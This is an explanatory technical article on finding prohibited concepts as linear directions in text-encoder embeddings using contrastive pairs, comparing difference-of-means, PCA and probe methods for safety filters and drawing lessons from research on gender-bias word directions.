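# Finding Prohibited Concepts as Linear Directions with Contrastive Word Pairs

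## What does it mean for a concept to be a direction, and how do contrasting pairs find it?

A text encoder is a model that turns a piece of text into a vector, called its embedding, which is a list of usually several hundred or several thousand numbers. Search engines compare embeddings to match queries with pages, and text-to-image generators use them to produce pictures. In the early 2010s, researchers noticed that subtracting one word's embedding from another's often isolates the difference in meaning between the two words. This suggests an easy way to recognise prohibited material. A developer writes harmless versions of a few harmful texts, subtracts the harmless embeddings from the harmful ones, and treats the result as a direction that represents harm. A filter can then score any new text by how far its embedding lies along that direction.

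The alternatives to a direction built from pairs either miss more harmful prompts or need more data or computation. A blacklist of words stops a prompt that contains "stabbing" but lets through one about a man pushing a blade between someone's ribs. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes adversarial and paraphrased prompts that get past the safety mechanisms built into image generators in practice. A trained classifier handles paraphrase better, but it needs many labelled examples, with a new set for each category of harm. Retraining the encoder takes even more work. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) rejects this option for CLIP, an encoder that places captions and images in one shared space, because retraining takes a lot of computation and memory and is hard to fit into existing systems. It trains a small network on top of CLIP's vectors instead. A direction built from pairs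 needs even less than that. The encoder stays frozen, meaning its weights don't change, and scoring a text takes one multiplication per coordinate.

### Embeddings and how to compare them

The dot product of two vectors multiplies their matching coordinates and adds up the results. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so it depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at a right angle, and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) scaled every word vector to length one before building a gender direction from word pairs such as she and he, so the two measures are equal for their word vectors. For vectors of unequal length, the measures can disagree badly, as an example below shows.

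The concept direction is a vector $v$ of length one. The projection score of an embedding $h$ is the dot product $h \cdot v$, which is the signed length of $h$'s projection onto the line through $v$.

The score's meaning depends on what the encoder embeds. Older systems such as word2vec store one static vector per word, regardless of the sentence. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) lists cases where this goes wrong, such as "bad" in the reply "not too bad actually", or "idiot" in a report of a friendly joke. "Gift" is another, since it means poison in German. Transformer encoders produce contextual vectors, so each word's embedding changes with the words around it. A direction built from isolated words may therefore differ from one built from whole sentences, even within a single encoder.

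A transformer also produces one vector per token (a word or a fragment of one), so getting a single vector for a text requires pooling, either by averaging or by picking one position. *Disciplined Diffusion* uses one CLIP vector per prompt, while Farashah and colleagues work with the token-level vectors. *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a method that combines the two, SAFREE, which uses one vector for each prohibited phrase to adjust the vector of every token in the prompt. The choice affects what a filter detects. If one token in a twenty-token prompt scores 10 and the others score 1, the average is 1.45, which looks harmless, while the maximum is 10. But a filter that uses the maximum can raise a false alarm on any of the twenty tokens.

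### From pairs to a direction

A contrastive pair consists of two texts meant to differ only in the concept of interest. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) changes a harmful prompt as little as possible, so that a violent scene becomes a non-violent one with the same subject, layout, lighting and style. It discards the pair if the rewrite still contains something unsafe, introduces another kind of harm or changes the rest of the meaning. *Keep It CALM* (2026) uses single words and short phrases, contrasting terms like "insult" and "mockery" with terms like "comment" and "joke". The harmless terms are closely related to the prohibited ones because subtracting an unrelated word like "teapot" from "insult" would also capture the differences between crockery and speech.

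In an invented encoder with three coordinates, two violent scenes have the embeddings (5,4,1) and (3,6,2), and their peaceful rewrites have (1,1,1) and (1,1,2). Subtracting the peaceful embedding from the violent one in each pair gives (4,3,0) and (2,5,0). The cosine between these differences is 0.85, an angle of about 31 degrees, so the two pairs give roughly the same direction for violence.

The simplest method uses only one pair. The difference (4,3,0), scaled to length one, gives the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0). This assumes that the two texts differ only in the intended concept, which is rarely true. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that one pair of words can correspond to several concepts at once, and *Contrastive Projection* (2026) reports that a contrast between two items rarely lies along a single axis.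 It therefore averages several contrasts that share the intended axis, so that differences along other axes cancel out.

Averaging the two differences gives (3,4,0), which has length 5, so the unit direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0). This is the method most of the literature uses, and it goes by the name difference of means, because for $n$ pairs

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{+}-h_i^{-}\right)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_i^{+}-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_i^{-}.$$

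The left side is the mean of the paired differences, and the right side is the average harmful embedding minus the average harmless one. In the example, the averages are (4,5,1.5) and (1,1,1.5), and their difference is again (3,4,0). The direction therefore doesn't depend on which harmful scene is paired with which harmless one. Swapping the two peaceful scenes changes the differences to (4,3,−1) and (2,5,1). Their average is still (3,4,0), but the agreement between them drops from 0.85 to 0.79. Braun makes both observations about steering vectors.

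Matching is useful because careful rewrites balance the two sets on subject, style and length, so these properties cancel out in the average. The method assumes that the concept shifts every embedding by about the same amount and that everything else varies at random from pair to pair. Averaging over more pairs shrinks the random differences, but it doesn't remove a difference that all the pairs share, for example if the violent texts are all more emotional.

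The right-hand side of the equation can be computed without matched pairs. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) subtract the average of the full dataset from the average of the examples that show the target behaviour.

Finding a direction with "a few pairs" probably means using dozens to a couple of hundred, rather than five. Braun computed directions for 36 behaviours from the internal activations (the vectors passed from layer to layer) of the chat model Llama 2 7B, and compared directions from small samples with a reference built from 500 pairs. For most behaviours, 100 pairs gave a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the reference, and 150 gave more than 0.95. The small samples were drawn from the same 500 pairs, which slightly inflates the agreement, and a stable direction can still be the wrong one.

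Principal component analysis (PCA) treats the differences as a cloud of points and finds the direction in which the cloud stretches furthest. The result depends heavily on centring, which means first subtracting the mean difference. Without centring, PCA on the example gives (0.59, 0.81, 0), almost exactly the difference of means. With centring, the two differences become (1,−1,0) and (−1,1,0), and the first component is (0.71, −0.71, 0). This direction captures how the two pairs differ from each other. It gives one violent scene a score of 0.71, the other −2.12, and both peaceful scenes 0, so no threshold separates violent from peaceful.

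Both versions are in use. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes PCA on mean-centred differences, and adds that the simple mean difference has often recovered directions better. *EasySteer* (2025), a software package for steering, offers a variant that centres each pair on its own midpoint. This preserves the contrast, because the two halves of a pair then sit at plus and minus half their difference. Flipping the sign of half the differences before centring also works, and in the example it returns (0.6, 0.8, 0) exactly. In every version the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so researchers need labels to decide which end is the harmful one.

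The remaining methods train a linear probe, a linear classifier fitted to the vectors of a frozen model. Logistic regression looks for the weights that best predict the labels, on the assumption that the log-odds of harm are a weighted sum of the coordinates. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) assumes in addition that the two classes are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix, as *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) puts it; in other words, two clouds of the same shape. Its direction is

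$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\left(\mu^{+}-\mu^{-}\right),$$

where $\mu^{+}$ and $\mu^{-}$ are the class means and $\Sigma$ is the covariance within the classes. If the clouds are round, this is just the difference of means. If they are elongated, LDA tilts away from the coordinates in which texts of the same class already vary a lot. In the example the direction comes out as (0.71, 0.71, 0).[^lda] Both violent scenes then score 6.36 and both peaceful ones 1.41, a perfect separation with no spread at all.

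That result is too good to trust, because four texts are easy to separate in three dimensions. In an encoder with a thousand coordinates, some direction will almost always separate a hundred texts perfectly, however they are labeled. Testing a probe on held-out texts is the only way to tell whether it has found a real pattern.

Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, compared the methods on 17 concepts in each of six language models with one to three billion parameters, using 200 training pairs and the same held-out texts for every method. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with 0.5 for chance. Difference of means averaged 0.965, LDA 0.997 and logistic regression 0.998. In 54 of the 102 combinations of model and concept, difference of means already reached 0.99 and logistic regression added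 0.002. In the 22 where it fell below 0.95, logistic regression added 0.119. One of the concepts that difference of means detected less well was the severity of threats, which would be useful for a safety filter, even though the models' activations contained that information.

Uncentred PCA trailed difference of means by 0.007 or less on average, but by 0.139 in the cases where the two directions had a cosine below 0.90. This suggests that computing both directions is a simple check, since disagreement between them warns that the pairs vary more among themselves than harmful texts differ from harmless ones. Difference of means seems a sensible default when there are few pairs. With hundreds of labelled texts, a probe is usually at least as good, but labelling that many texts takes away much of the effort saved by using a few pairs.

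### Scoring, erasing and steering

A filter can use the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) in three ways. The table shows the results of each for the four original scenes and two new texts, one a permitted description of surgery and the other a harmful text of a kind the pairs did not include.

| Text | Embedding | Score | After erasing | After subtracting (3,4,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent scene A | (5,4,1) | 6.2 | (1.28, −0.96, 1) | (2,0,1) |
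| Violent scene B | (3,6,2) | 6.6 | (−0.96, 0.72, 2) | (0,2,2) |
| Peaceful version of A | (1,1,1) | 1.4 | (0.16, −0.12, 1) | (−2,−3,1) |
| Peaceful version of B | (1,1,2) | 1.4 | (0.16, −0.12, 2) | (−2,−3,2) |
| Surgery | (4,3,3) | 4.8 | (1.12, −0.84, 3) | (1,−1,3) |
| Other harmful text | (1,1,6) | 1.4 | (0.16, −0.12, 6) | (−2,−3,6) |

The filter blocks text that scores above a threshold. The violent scenes average 6.4 and the peaceful ones 1.4, so the natural threshold is the midpoint, 3.9. Surgery scores 4.8, so the filter wrongly blocks it. This is a failure of selectivity, the extent to which a direction avoids flagging permitted content. Such failures tend to occur with safety-adjacent text, which is permitted but resembles prohibited text. The other harmful text scores 1.4 and passes the filter, which is a failure of coverage, the share of prohibited content that the direction captures.

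Changing the threshold can fix only the mistake about surgery. A threshold of 5 would let the surgery text through and still block both violent scenes. No threshold can separate the missed text from the two peaceful scenes, because all three have the same score. The missed text is harmful because of its third coordinate. The pairs don't differ in that coordinate, so adding more pairs of the same kind wouldn't help detect the harm.

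The choice between dot product and cosine also matters here. Surgery scores much higher than the peaceful version of A by dot product (4.8 against 1.4) but almost the same by cosine (0.82 against 0.81), because the peaceful scene's vector is short but points roughly in the concept's direction.

Erasing the concept subtracts from each embedding its component along the direction, $h-(h\cdot v)\,v$, so that every text scores zero. For surgery, this removes 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) and leaves (1.12, −0.84, 3). The missed text keeps its 6 in the third coordinate. An embedding can score zero along one direction and still encode the concept. Formally guaranteeing erasure takes more than this subtraction.

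Steering adds a fixed multiple of the direction, $h+\alpha v$, or subtracts it. The last column of the table shows the scores after subtracting the whole mean difference, which lowers every score by exactly 5. The violent scenes end up near the peaceful scenes' original scores, while the peaceful scenes drop to a score of −3.6, in a region where the encoder may never have placed a real text. In language models, steering usually changes the internal activations while the model is writing. For example, Venhoff and colleagues add such a vector to make a reasoning model abandon its current approach more often, and subtract it to make the model do so less often.

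We can't tell from the invented encoder whether steering would work on images. Subtracting (3,4,0) from a violent scene's vector produces a vector close to those of peaceful scenes, but what an image generator would draw from that vector depends on the generator.

### The linear representation hypothesis

This arithmetic works on any vectors, but its results are meaningful only if the model organises its vectors suitably. The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that models do this by representing high-level concepts as directions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, noted that people used the idea in at least three senses. In the subspace sense, the differences between paired texts all lie along a common line (a subspace is the set of all combinations of one or more directions, and a line is the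 smallest useful case). In the measurement sense, a linear probe can read the concept from the vector. In the intervention sense, adding a suitable vector changes the concept in the model's output and leaves other concepts alone.

A concept can be a direction in the subspace sense even when projecting onto that direction separates harmful texts from harmless ones poorly. Suppose ten harmless texts sit at 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9 on a single coordinate, and the harmful version of each sits one step higher. All ten differences are identical, so the subspace sense holds perfectly. Yet the projection score has an AUC of about 0.6, barely better than chance, because the texts differ from each other far more than harm moves them. Subtracting within pairs cancels this variation when building the direction, but a filter scoring a single new text has no paired text to subtract.

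Conversely, two harmful texts could be at (5,1) and (1,5), with both harmless partners at (1,1). The two pairs' differences are at right angles, so they do not lie along a common line, but the sum of the coordinates separates the harmful texts from the harmless ones without error.

Finding a concept's direction with a probe does not guarantee that editing the direction will change the model's output. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes the formation of a representation (a probe can find the concept) from its use (the model's later computation depends on it). A probe alone is evidence only for formation. For example, a model that screens résumés may represent an applicant's gender without basing its decision on it (Fel, Kowal et al., 2026, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*). Editing the gender direction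 in such a model would not change its decisions.

The best evidence that one direction can fit all the senses at once comes from Park and colleagues, who tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Most were grammatical or factual, such as verb forms, country and capital, male and female, or English and French. For each word pair, they computed the concept's direction from the other pairs and checked whether the left-out pair's difference aligned with it better than the differences between 100,000 random word pairs did. It did for 26 concepts, all except the relation between a thing and its part. The French–Spanish direction also separated passages from the French and Spanish Wikipedias, and the male–female direction did not, as one would hope. When they moved the model's vector for "Long live the" along the male–female direction, "queen" replaced "king" as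 the most likely next word.

Before adding the average word difference, they multiplied it by the inverse covariance matrix of the vocabulary's vectors, which amounts to replacing the ordinary dot product with another one. They did this because the probability a language model assigns to a word depends only on the product of a context vector and a word vector. One can stretch all the word vectors and shrink the context vectors to compensate without changing any prediction, so training does not settle which lengths and angles are the true ones.

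The same freedom can change a filter's decision. In the earlier example, a text at (1,5,1) scores 4.6, above the threshold of 3.9. Doubling the first coordinate of every embedding neither adds nor removes information, but once the direction and midpoint are recomputed, the text scores 4.4, below the new threshold of 5.8, and passes the filter.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) traces the problem to the fact that displacements between embeddings and the probes that read them are different mathematical objects, even though a computer stores both as lists of equal length. When the coordinates stretch, displacements stretch too, but a probe has to shrink to keep its readings constant. Computing a difference of means doesn't require choosing a dot product, but using the result as a probe does, as do PCA and cosine similarity. The ordinary dot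 product is somewhat easier to justify for CLIP than for a language model, because CLIP's training compares finished text and image vectors by cosine.

It is unclear how far the result of Park and colleagues applies to harm. Their theory covers only the last layer of a model, as Lee and colleagues stress, and it needs concepts that single-word pairs can express. Truthfulness has no such pairs. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, add that many concepts, such as whether a text is about an animal, have no natural contrast. Violence arguably has none either. Its opposite might be peace, sport or an empty street, so whoever writes the harmless halves of the pairs has to choose among these.

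The weak form of the linear representation hypothesis says that some concepts are directions, and the strong form says that all are. The strong form is false, since language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for instance, which takes two dimensions. What *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) calls the linear subspace hypothesis is a different claim, that a linear subspace contains all the information about a given concept. Erasure by projection relies on something like this, but scoring does not, because a filter can work well with part of the information.

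The weak form has the opposite problem, since almost nothing could refute it. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, concept and data behind every claim, and whether it concerns formation or use. Their examples suggest that these details matter. GloVe word vectors reportedly solved 75% of one set of analogies but under 30% of a larger one. Linear probes on a network trained on the board game Othello identified black and white pieces with only 62–75% accuracy, but reached 99% once the researchers relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours". The relabelling did not change how well the network played. Someone building a safety filter must likewise choose whether the pairs contrast violent with peaceful or forbidden with allowed.

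[^lda]: The covariance matrix of these four points has no inverse. A standard fix is to add a small amount to its diagonal, and the direction given is the limit as that amount shrinks to zero.

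## What did research on gender bias learn about directions built from word pairs?

Researchers have probably tested directions built from word pairs more thoroughly for gender than for any kind of harm. Gender is also an unusually easy case, because English has many pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", that differ in little besides gender, and people mostly agree on which gender each word refers to. Violence and self-harm have nothing comparable, so any problem found with gender is likely to be worse for them.

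### Building a direction from ten pairs

Bolukbasi and colleagues studied word2vec vectors with 300 coordinates, trained on Google News articles. They began with a single pair, subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she", and scored the names of occupations by their projection onto the difference. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the female end, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" at the male end. For each occupation, ten American crowd workers then judged whether it was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The rank correlation between their ratings and the projections was 0.51, so the direction captured much of the stereotype but far from all of it. GloVe vectors trained on web pages ranked the occupations similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between the GloVe and word2vec projections.

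A single pair is unreliable because words have several uses. "Man" can be an exclamation, a verb ("man the station") or a word for people in general. The team therefore collected ten pairs and tested each one on two lists of words that crowd workers had suggested, each with 50 female and 50 male words. One list contained words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress" and "menswear", and the other contained stereotypes, such as "sewing" and "football". A word counted as female if its vector was closer to that of the pair's female word than to that of the male word.

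| Pair | Correct on definitions | Correct on stereotypes |
|---|---|---|
| she, he | 92% | 89% |
| her, his | 84% | 87% |
| woman, man | 90% | 83% |
| Mary, John | 75% | 87% |
| herself, himself | 93% | 89% |
| daughter, son | 93% | 91% |
| mother, father | 91% | 85% |
| gal, guy | 85% | 85% |
| girl, boy | 90% | 86% |
| female, male | 84% | 75% |

All ten pairs in the table did much better than the 50% expected by chance. The pair that names the concept outright, "female" and "male", was the worst of the ten on stereotypes and tied for second worst on definitions. This suggests that the most literal pair, such as "violent" and "peaceful" for a violence direction, isn't necessarily a good one to start with.

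To combine the pairs, Bolukbasi and colleagues used the variant of PCA that centres each pair on its own midpoint. If the ten differences had nothing in common, each component would explain roughly a tenth of the variance. The team checked this by averaging over 1,000 draws of ten random vectors, and the explained variance declined gradually from one component to the next. For the gender pairs, the first component alone explained more than half of the variance, and the team took it as the gender direction $g$.

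### Measuring and removing the bias

They then defined the direct bias of an encoder as the average size of the gender component over a set $N$ of words that ought to be neutral:

$$\mathrm{DirectBias}_c=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w\in N}\left|\cos(w,g)\right|^c$$

The exponent $c$ controls how strict the measure is. With $c=0$, every word that isn't exactly perpendicular to $g$ counts in full, which might suit college admissions, where even a slight preference is unacceptable. With $c=1$, a word counts in proportion to its cosine with $g$. For 327 occupations, $c=1$ gave a direct bias of 0.08, and Bolukbasi and colleagues read this as confirmation that many occupations have a substantial gender component. But a random direction in 300 dimensions has an average absolute cosine of about 0.05 with any given word, which makes 0.08 less impressive. The typical occupation is therefore close to zero on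 the gender scale, and a small change in the direction can move it to the other side.

Their method for removing the bias, hard debiasing, has two steps. The first, neutralising, removes the gender component from every word that should be neutral, as in the previous section, and rescales the result to length one. Neutralising alone is not enough, because the two words of a pair can also differ in ways unrelated to $g$. Suppose the first of three coordinates is gender, and "grandmother" is at (0.6, 0.8, 0), "grandfather" at (−0.6, 0, 0.8) and "babysit" at (0.28, 0.96, 0). Neutralising moves "babysit" to (0, 1, 0). Its dot product is then 0.8 with "grandmother" and 0 with "grandfather", so it is still closer to "grandmother".

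Equalising fixes this by replacing everything outside the gender direction with the pair's average, here (0, 0.4, 0.4), and then placing the two words at equal distances on either side along $g$ so that each has length one. "Grandmother" becomes (0.82, 0.4, 0.4) and "grandfather" becomes (−0.82, 0.4, 0.4), and "babysit" now has a dot product of 0.4 with both. The step works from the midpoint of each pair rather than from zero because zero isn't always neutral. In the real vectors, even "male" had a positive score, which is on the female side, though its score was smaller than that of "female".

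A gender direction doesn't distinguish words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen", from words that are gendered by stereotype, such as "nurse". Bolukbasi and colleagues had to make that distinction separately. They compiled 218 gender-specific words with the help of dictionary definitions, then trained a linear classifier to extend the list to the full vocabulary of 3 million, which produced 6,449 words to leave unchanged. Similarly, a violence direction would not be enough to decide which high-scoring texts to block.

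Hard debiasing worked well in the original paper's tests. Crowd workers judged 19% of the top 150 "she is to he" analogies stereotypical before debiasing and 6% after. Performance on standard tests of word similarity and analogy barely changed. But Gonen and Goldberg later found that much of the bias survives the procedure.

A striking analogy is poor evidence that a direction represents a concept, and the correlation with crowd ratings is better evidence. To complete "man is to computer programmer as woman is to ...", the usual program subtracts "man" from "computer programmer", adds "woman", and returns the nearest word that isn't one of the three inputs. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, point out that "man" and "woman" have a cosine of 0.77, so swapping them moves the vector only a little, and the answer will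 usually be a close neighbour of "computer programmer". "Homemaker" is fairly close to it, with a cosine of 0.50. The same procedure completes "man is to apple as woman is to ..." with "apples". On 550 word pairs unrelated to gender, it returned the expected partner 22% of the time, and 76% of the time for plurals. This doesn't explain why the program returned "homemaker" rather than another neighbour of "computer programmer", so gender may still have played a part.

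### How similar pairs can give opposite answers

Bolukbasi and colleagues warned that the ten differences, which would ideally be the same vector, aren't even parallel, for three reasons. Words have other meanings, as when a law "grandfathers" an existing arrangement. Pairs also carry their own associations. For example, "grandmother" is more strongly linked to "babysit" than other female words are. Finally, how often words occur together varies randomly in any finite collection of text.

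Zhang and colleagues measured how much the choice of word pair matters in the same Google News vectors. They labelled 320 professions as female or male with each of the ten pairs separately, using the sign of the score. The labels from different pairs agreed with a kappa of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Only about a quarter of the professions got the same label from all ten pairs. RIPA, a score that leaves each word's vector at its original length, gave a kappa of 0.42. With RIPA, "surgeon" is male when the pair is "she" and "he" but female when it is "woman" and "man". A third score, which counts how many of a word's 100 nearest neighbours lean female or male, gave a lower kappa of 0.29.

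Small changes in spelling had similar effects. With the same pair and the same score, "surgeon" was labelled male and "surgeons" female. Replacing the pair "gal" and "guy" with "Gal" and "Guy" changed the labels so much that agreement between the two versions was 0.03, practically chance level.

Yet the ten difference vectors were similar by the usual standards, with an average cosine of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues found that differences between random words had an average cosine of 0.00 and a standard deviation of 0.09, so 0.5 is more than five standard deviations above chance. It also fits the dominant first component that Bolukbasi and colleagues found, since the first component of ten unit vectors with an average cosine of 0.5 must explain at least 55% of the variance.

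Two difference vectors with a cosine of 0.5 are similar, but they can still give the same word opposite labels because they are 60 degrees apart. A word's label depends on which side of a boundary it falls, and the boundary is the plane at right angles to the difference vector. The two boundaries are therefore also 60 degrees apart, and any word between them is female by one pair and male by the other. If word vectors pointed equally often in every direction, one third of them (60/180) would get opposite labels. The real figure seems to be slightly lower. A kappa of 0.45 corresponds to about 27% disagreement if the two labels are equally common, and 28% of the professions changed their RIPA label when Zhang and colleagues replaced "man" and "woman" with "king" and "queen".

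The labels differ mostly for weakly gendered words. The second difference vector equals 0.5 times the first plus 0.87 times a vector $u$ at right angles to it, where $u$ stands for whatever else distinguishes the two pairs, such as royalty or informality. A word that scores 0.1 on the first vector and −0.2 on $u$ scores 0.05 − 0.17 = −0.12 on the second, so its label flips. A strongly gendered word that scores 0.6 on the first vector would flip only if it scored below −0.35 on $u$.

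This probably explains much of the gap between the high accuracies in the table above and the poor results of Zhang and colleagues. The crowd workers gave the first words that came to mind, whereas most professions are near the boundary. When Zhang and colleagues tried personality traits from a 1974 inventory of gender stereotypes, such as "assertive" and "compassionate", the pairs did only slightly better than chance, with an average kappa of 0.17 to 0.19 depending on the score. On animal names such as "lioness" and "rooster", the best of the three scores had an average kappa of 0.42, or 71% correct. Some of those errors come from words like "lion", which can mean either sex.

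A safety filter separates texts at a threshold rather than at zero, but the geometry is the same. Replacing the word pairs would hardly affect how the filter classifies a graphic description of a killing, but it could easily change the result for texts near the threshold, such as a boxing report or a crime novel, where people most need the filter to be right.

### What averaging can fix

Zhang and colleagues tested pairs one at a time, but averaging over pairs helps a lot. In *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) examined which parts of a gender bias measurement are repeatable. They trained word vectors on Wikipedia and two Reddit forums, with 32 random seeds for each combination of corpus and training algorithm, and measured bias using 23 gender pairs.

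Scores were mostly consistent from one training run to the next, but rare words were less reliable. The share of unreliable words was about ten times higher in the full vocabulary than in a list of 10,000 common words. The 23 pairs taken together were also acceptably consistent. The choice of scoring rule was a bigger problem. Du and colleagues compared the same three rules as Zhang and colleagues and found that the rules agreed poorly for most words and most pairs, even though their scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.92 across words. The algorithm that produced the vectors accounted for 43% of the variation in how well the rules agreed on a word.

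Acceptable consistency across pairs may seem to contradict the finding that single pairs often disagree. It doesn't, because Du and colleagues used Cronbach's alpha, which measures how stable the combined score is. For $n$ pairs whose scores vary equally and have an average correlation of $r$,

$$\alpha=\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

With 23 pairs, alpha can reach 0.7, the conventional threshold for acceptable consistency, with an average correlation of only 0.09. A good alpha therefore shows that the average of the pairs is stable, even if individual pairs hardly agree.

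The same formula gives the expected cosine between two directions if each is the average of $n$ differences and $r$ is the typical cosine between single differences. For gender, with $r=0.5$, directions from two separate sets of ten pairs should have a cosine of about 0.91. More complex concepts need far more examples. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) had language models write over 2 million short stories for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as physical violence and physical safety. For each pair, they computed a difference of means from the activations of current language models. With 8 stories per side, two independently computed directions had a median cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47, depending on the model. By the formula, these figures imply an $r$ of 0.07 to 0.10 and a cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 for 128 stories per side, which matches their measurements.

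One gender pair seems to stabilize a direction about as much as roughly ten pairs of stories, and matching the stability of ten gender pairs takes more than a hundred stories on each side. The comparison is rough because the gender pairs use static word vectors, while the stories use activations from much larger models.

Even the unstable directions from 8 stories classified new stories well, with a median AUC of 0.81 to 0.93. Good classification on test data therefore doesn't mean that another developer using different examples would find the same direction. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, found a more extreme case. They contrasted pleased and annoyed messages on the same topic in English, Hausa and Yoruba, and compared directions from separate halves of the topics. When they used each message's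 final token, the cosine between the two halves' directions was 0.74 to 0.87 for English but 0.10 to 0.40 for Yoruba. In the model with the lowest cosine, 0.10, a linear probe at the same layer still classified 62.5% of the Yoruba messages correctly.

### What averaging can't fix

Averaging does not remove a bias that runs through the whole word list. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 lists of seed words (the words researchers use to define a concept) from 18 influential papers on bias. Seven of the papers had reused lists from earlier work. Antoniak and Mimno then tested how the choice of list would affect a hypothetical scholar studying whether book reviewers describe women more negatively in one genre than in another. They compared six published lists of "female" words with a set of unpleasant words, using vectors trained on reviews of romances and vectors trained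 on reviews of history and biography. Some lists showed no clear difference between the genres, while others showed a large one, so the scholar's conclusion would depend on which paper the list came from.

van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rewrote the code from scratch because the original was not public, and again found large differences between the lists. Their appendix prints the words, which helps explain the differences. One list contains "woman", "girl" and "she", while another contains "nanny", "hairdresser", "nurse" and "homemaker", which are stereotypes about women and so represent a different concept.

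Other lists assumed the associations they were used to measure. Antoniak and Mimno found "mom" among the seeds for domestic work, which guarantees a link between women and housework, and "fat" and "wrinkled" among the seeds for ugliness. Lists of violent words could easily have the same flaw. If a list contained the names of weapons and of places in the news because of a war, the direction would partly represent that war. Adding more words of the same kind would make the direction more stable but wouldn't correct this.

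How the words are paired can matter too. Antoniak and Mimno kept the ten female and ten male words of Bolukbasi and colleagues but paired them at random, so that "she" might go with "father". No single component dominated after that, and the words at the two ends of the first component no longer divided clearly into female and male. In the reproduction, "she" and "his" were next to each other at one end. Shuffling made no significant difference for lists of names. For pairs about social class, such as "richest" and "poorest", the first component explained more variance after shuffling than before.

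PCA on word-pair differences can return a different direction when the same words are paired differently. Suppose the first coordinate is gender and the second is family, with "she" at (1,0), "he" at (−1,0), "mother" at (1,3) and "father" at (−1,3). Pairing "she" with "he" and "mother" with "father" gives two differences of (2,0), so PCA returns the gender axis. Pairing "she" with "father" and "mother" with "he" gives (2,−3) and (2,3). The first component is then the family axis, (0,1), which explains 69% of the variance and gives "she" and "he" the same score. The difference of means is (2,0) with either pairing, which is a good reason to prefer it when no natural pairing exists. The example also shows that a first component can explain most of the variance without representing the intended concept.

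Lists that resemble each other cause a different problem. Antoniak and Mimno generated random lists of related words and found that the more similar two lists were, the less variance the first component explained, with a correlation of −0.67. In an extreme case among the published lists, the surname lists for Black and white Americans both contained "Harris" and "Robinson", and the resulting direction hardly separated the two lists. Van der Togt and colleagues confirmed the pattern for Wikipedia and newspaper text. In the book reviews, the relationship between similarity and explained variance was absent or slightly reversed, but similar lists were harder to separate in every corpus.

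This suggests a trade-off in writing contrastive pairs. Careful matching removes unwanted differences, but it also makes the two sides more alike, which leaves less signal relative to the remaining noise. Scherbakov and colleagues found that the more similar the words on the two sides were, the more stories it took to get a stable direction. "Truthfulness" against "lying" was among the slowest 5% of their pairs to stabilize in every model. Closely matched pairs are probably still worth writing, but they need more examples.

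These measures of stability don't show that a direction represents the right thing, and Du and colleagues say explicitly that they did not test this. Said and colleagues found a very stable direction that represented the wrong thing. In one model's Yoruba vectors, directions from separate halves of the topics agreed at 0.94, which would normally be an excellent result, but the method had found length. The direction was almost identical to the one separating long messages from short ones, with a cosine of 0.997.

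### Concepts without an opposite

Word pairs still isolate gender well in newer models. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) reports that differences between male and female words separate cleanly from random differences in language models, while differences between languages mostly separate only partially. One reason is surely that English has so many pairs of words that differ in little besides gender. For other concepts, researchers have to make up the opposites. In *Concept Component Analysis* (2026), the pairs for politeness include "sorry" and "shut-up", and those for respect include "sir" and "dude". But "sorry" is an apology and "shut-up" is a command, so they differ in more than politeness. "Sir" and "dude" differ in formality at least as much as in respect, since friends call each other "dude" without disrespect.

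Looking up antonyms automatically doesn't help with words like "stabbing" or "bomb", which have none. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (2025) describes a system that searches ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, for a word's antonym and substitutes a random word if there is none. It also notes that antonyms are easier to generate than neutral replacements, because what counts as neutral is more ambiguous and subjective.

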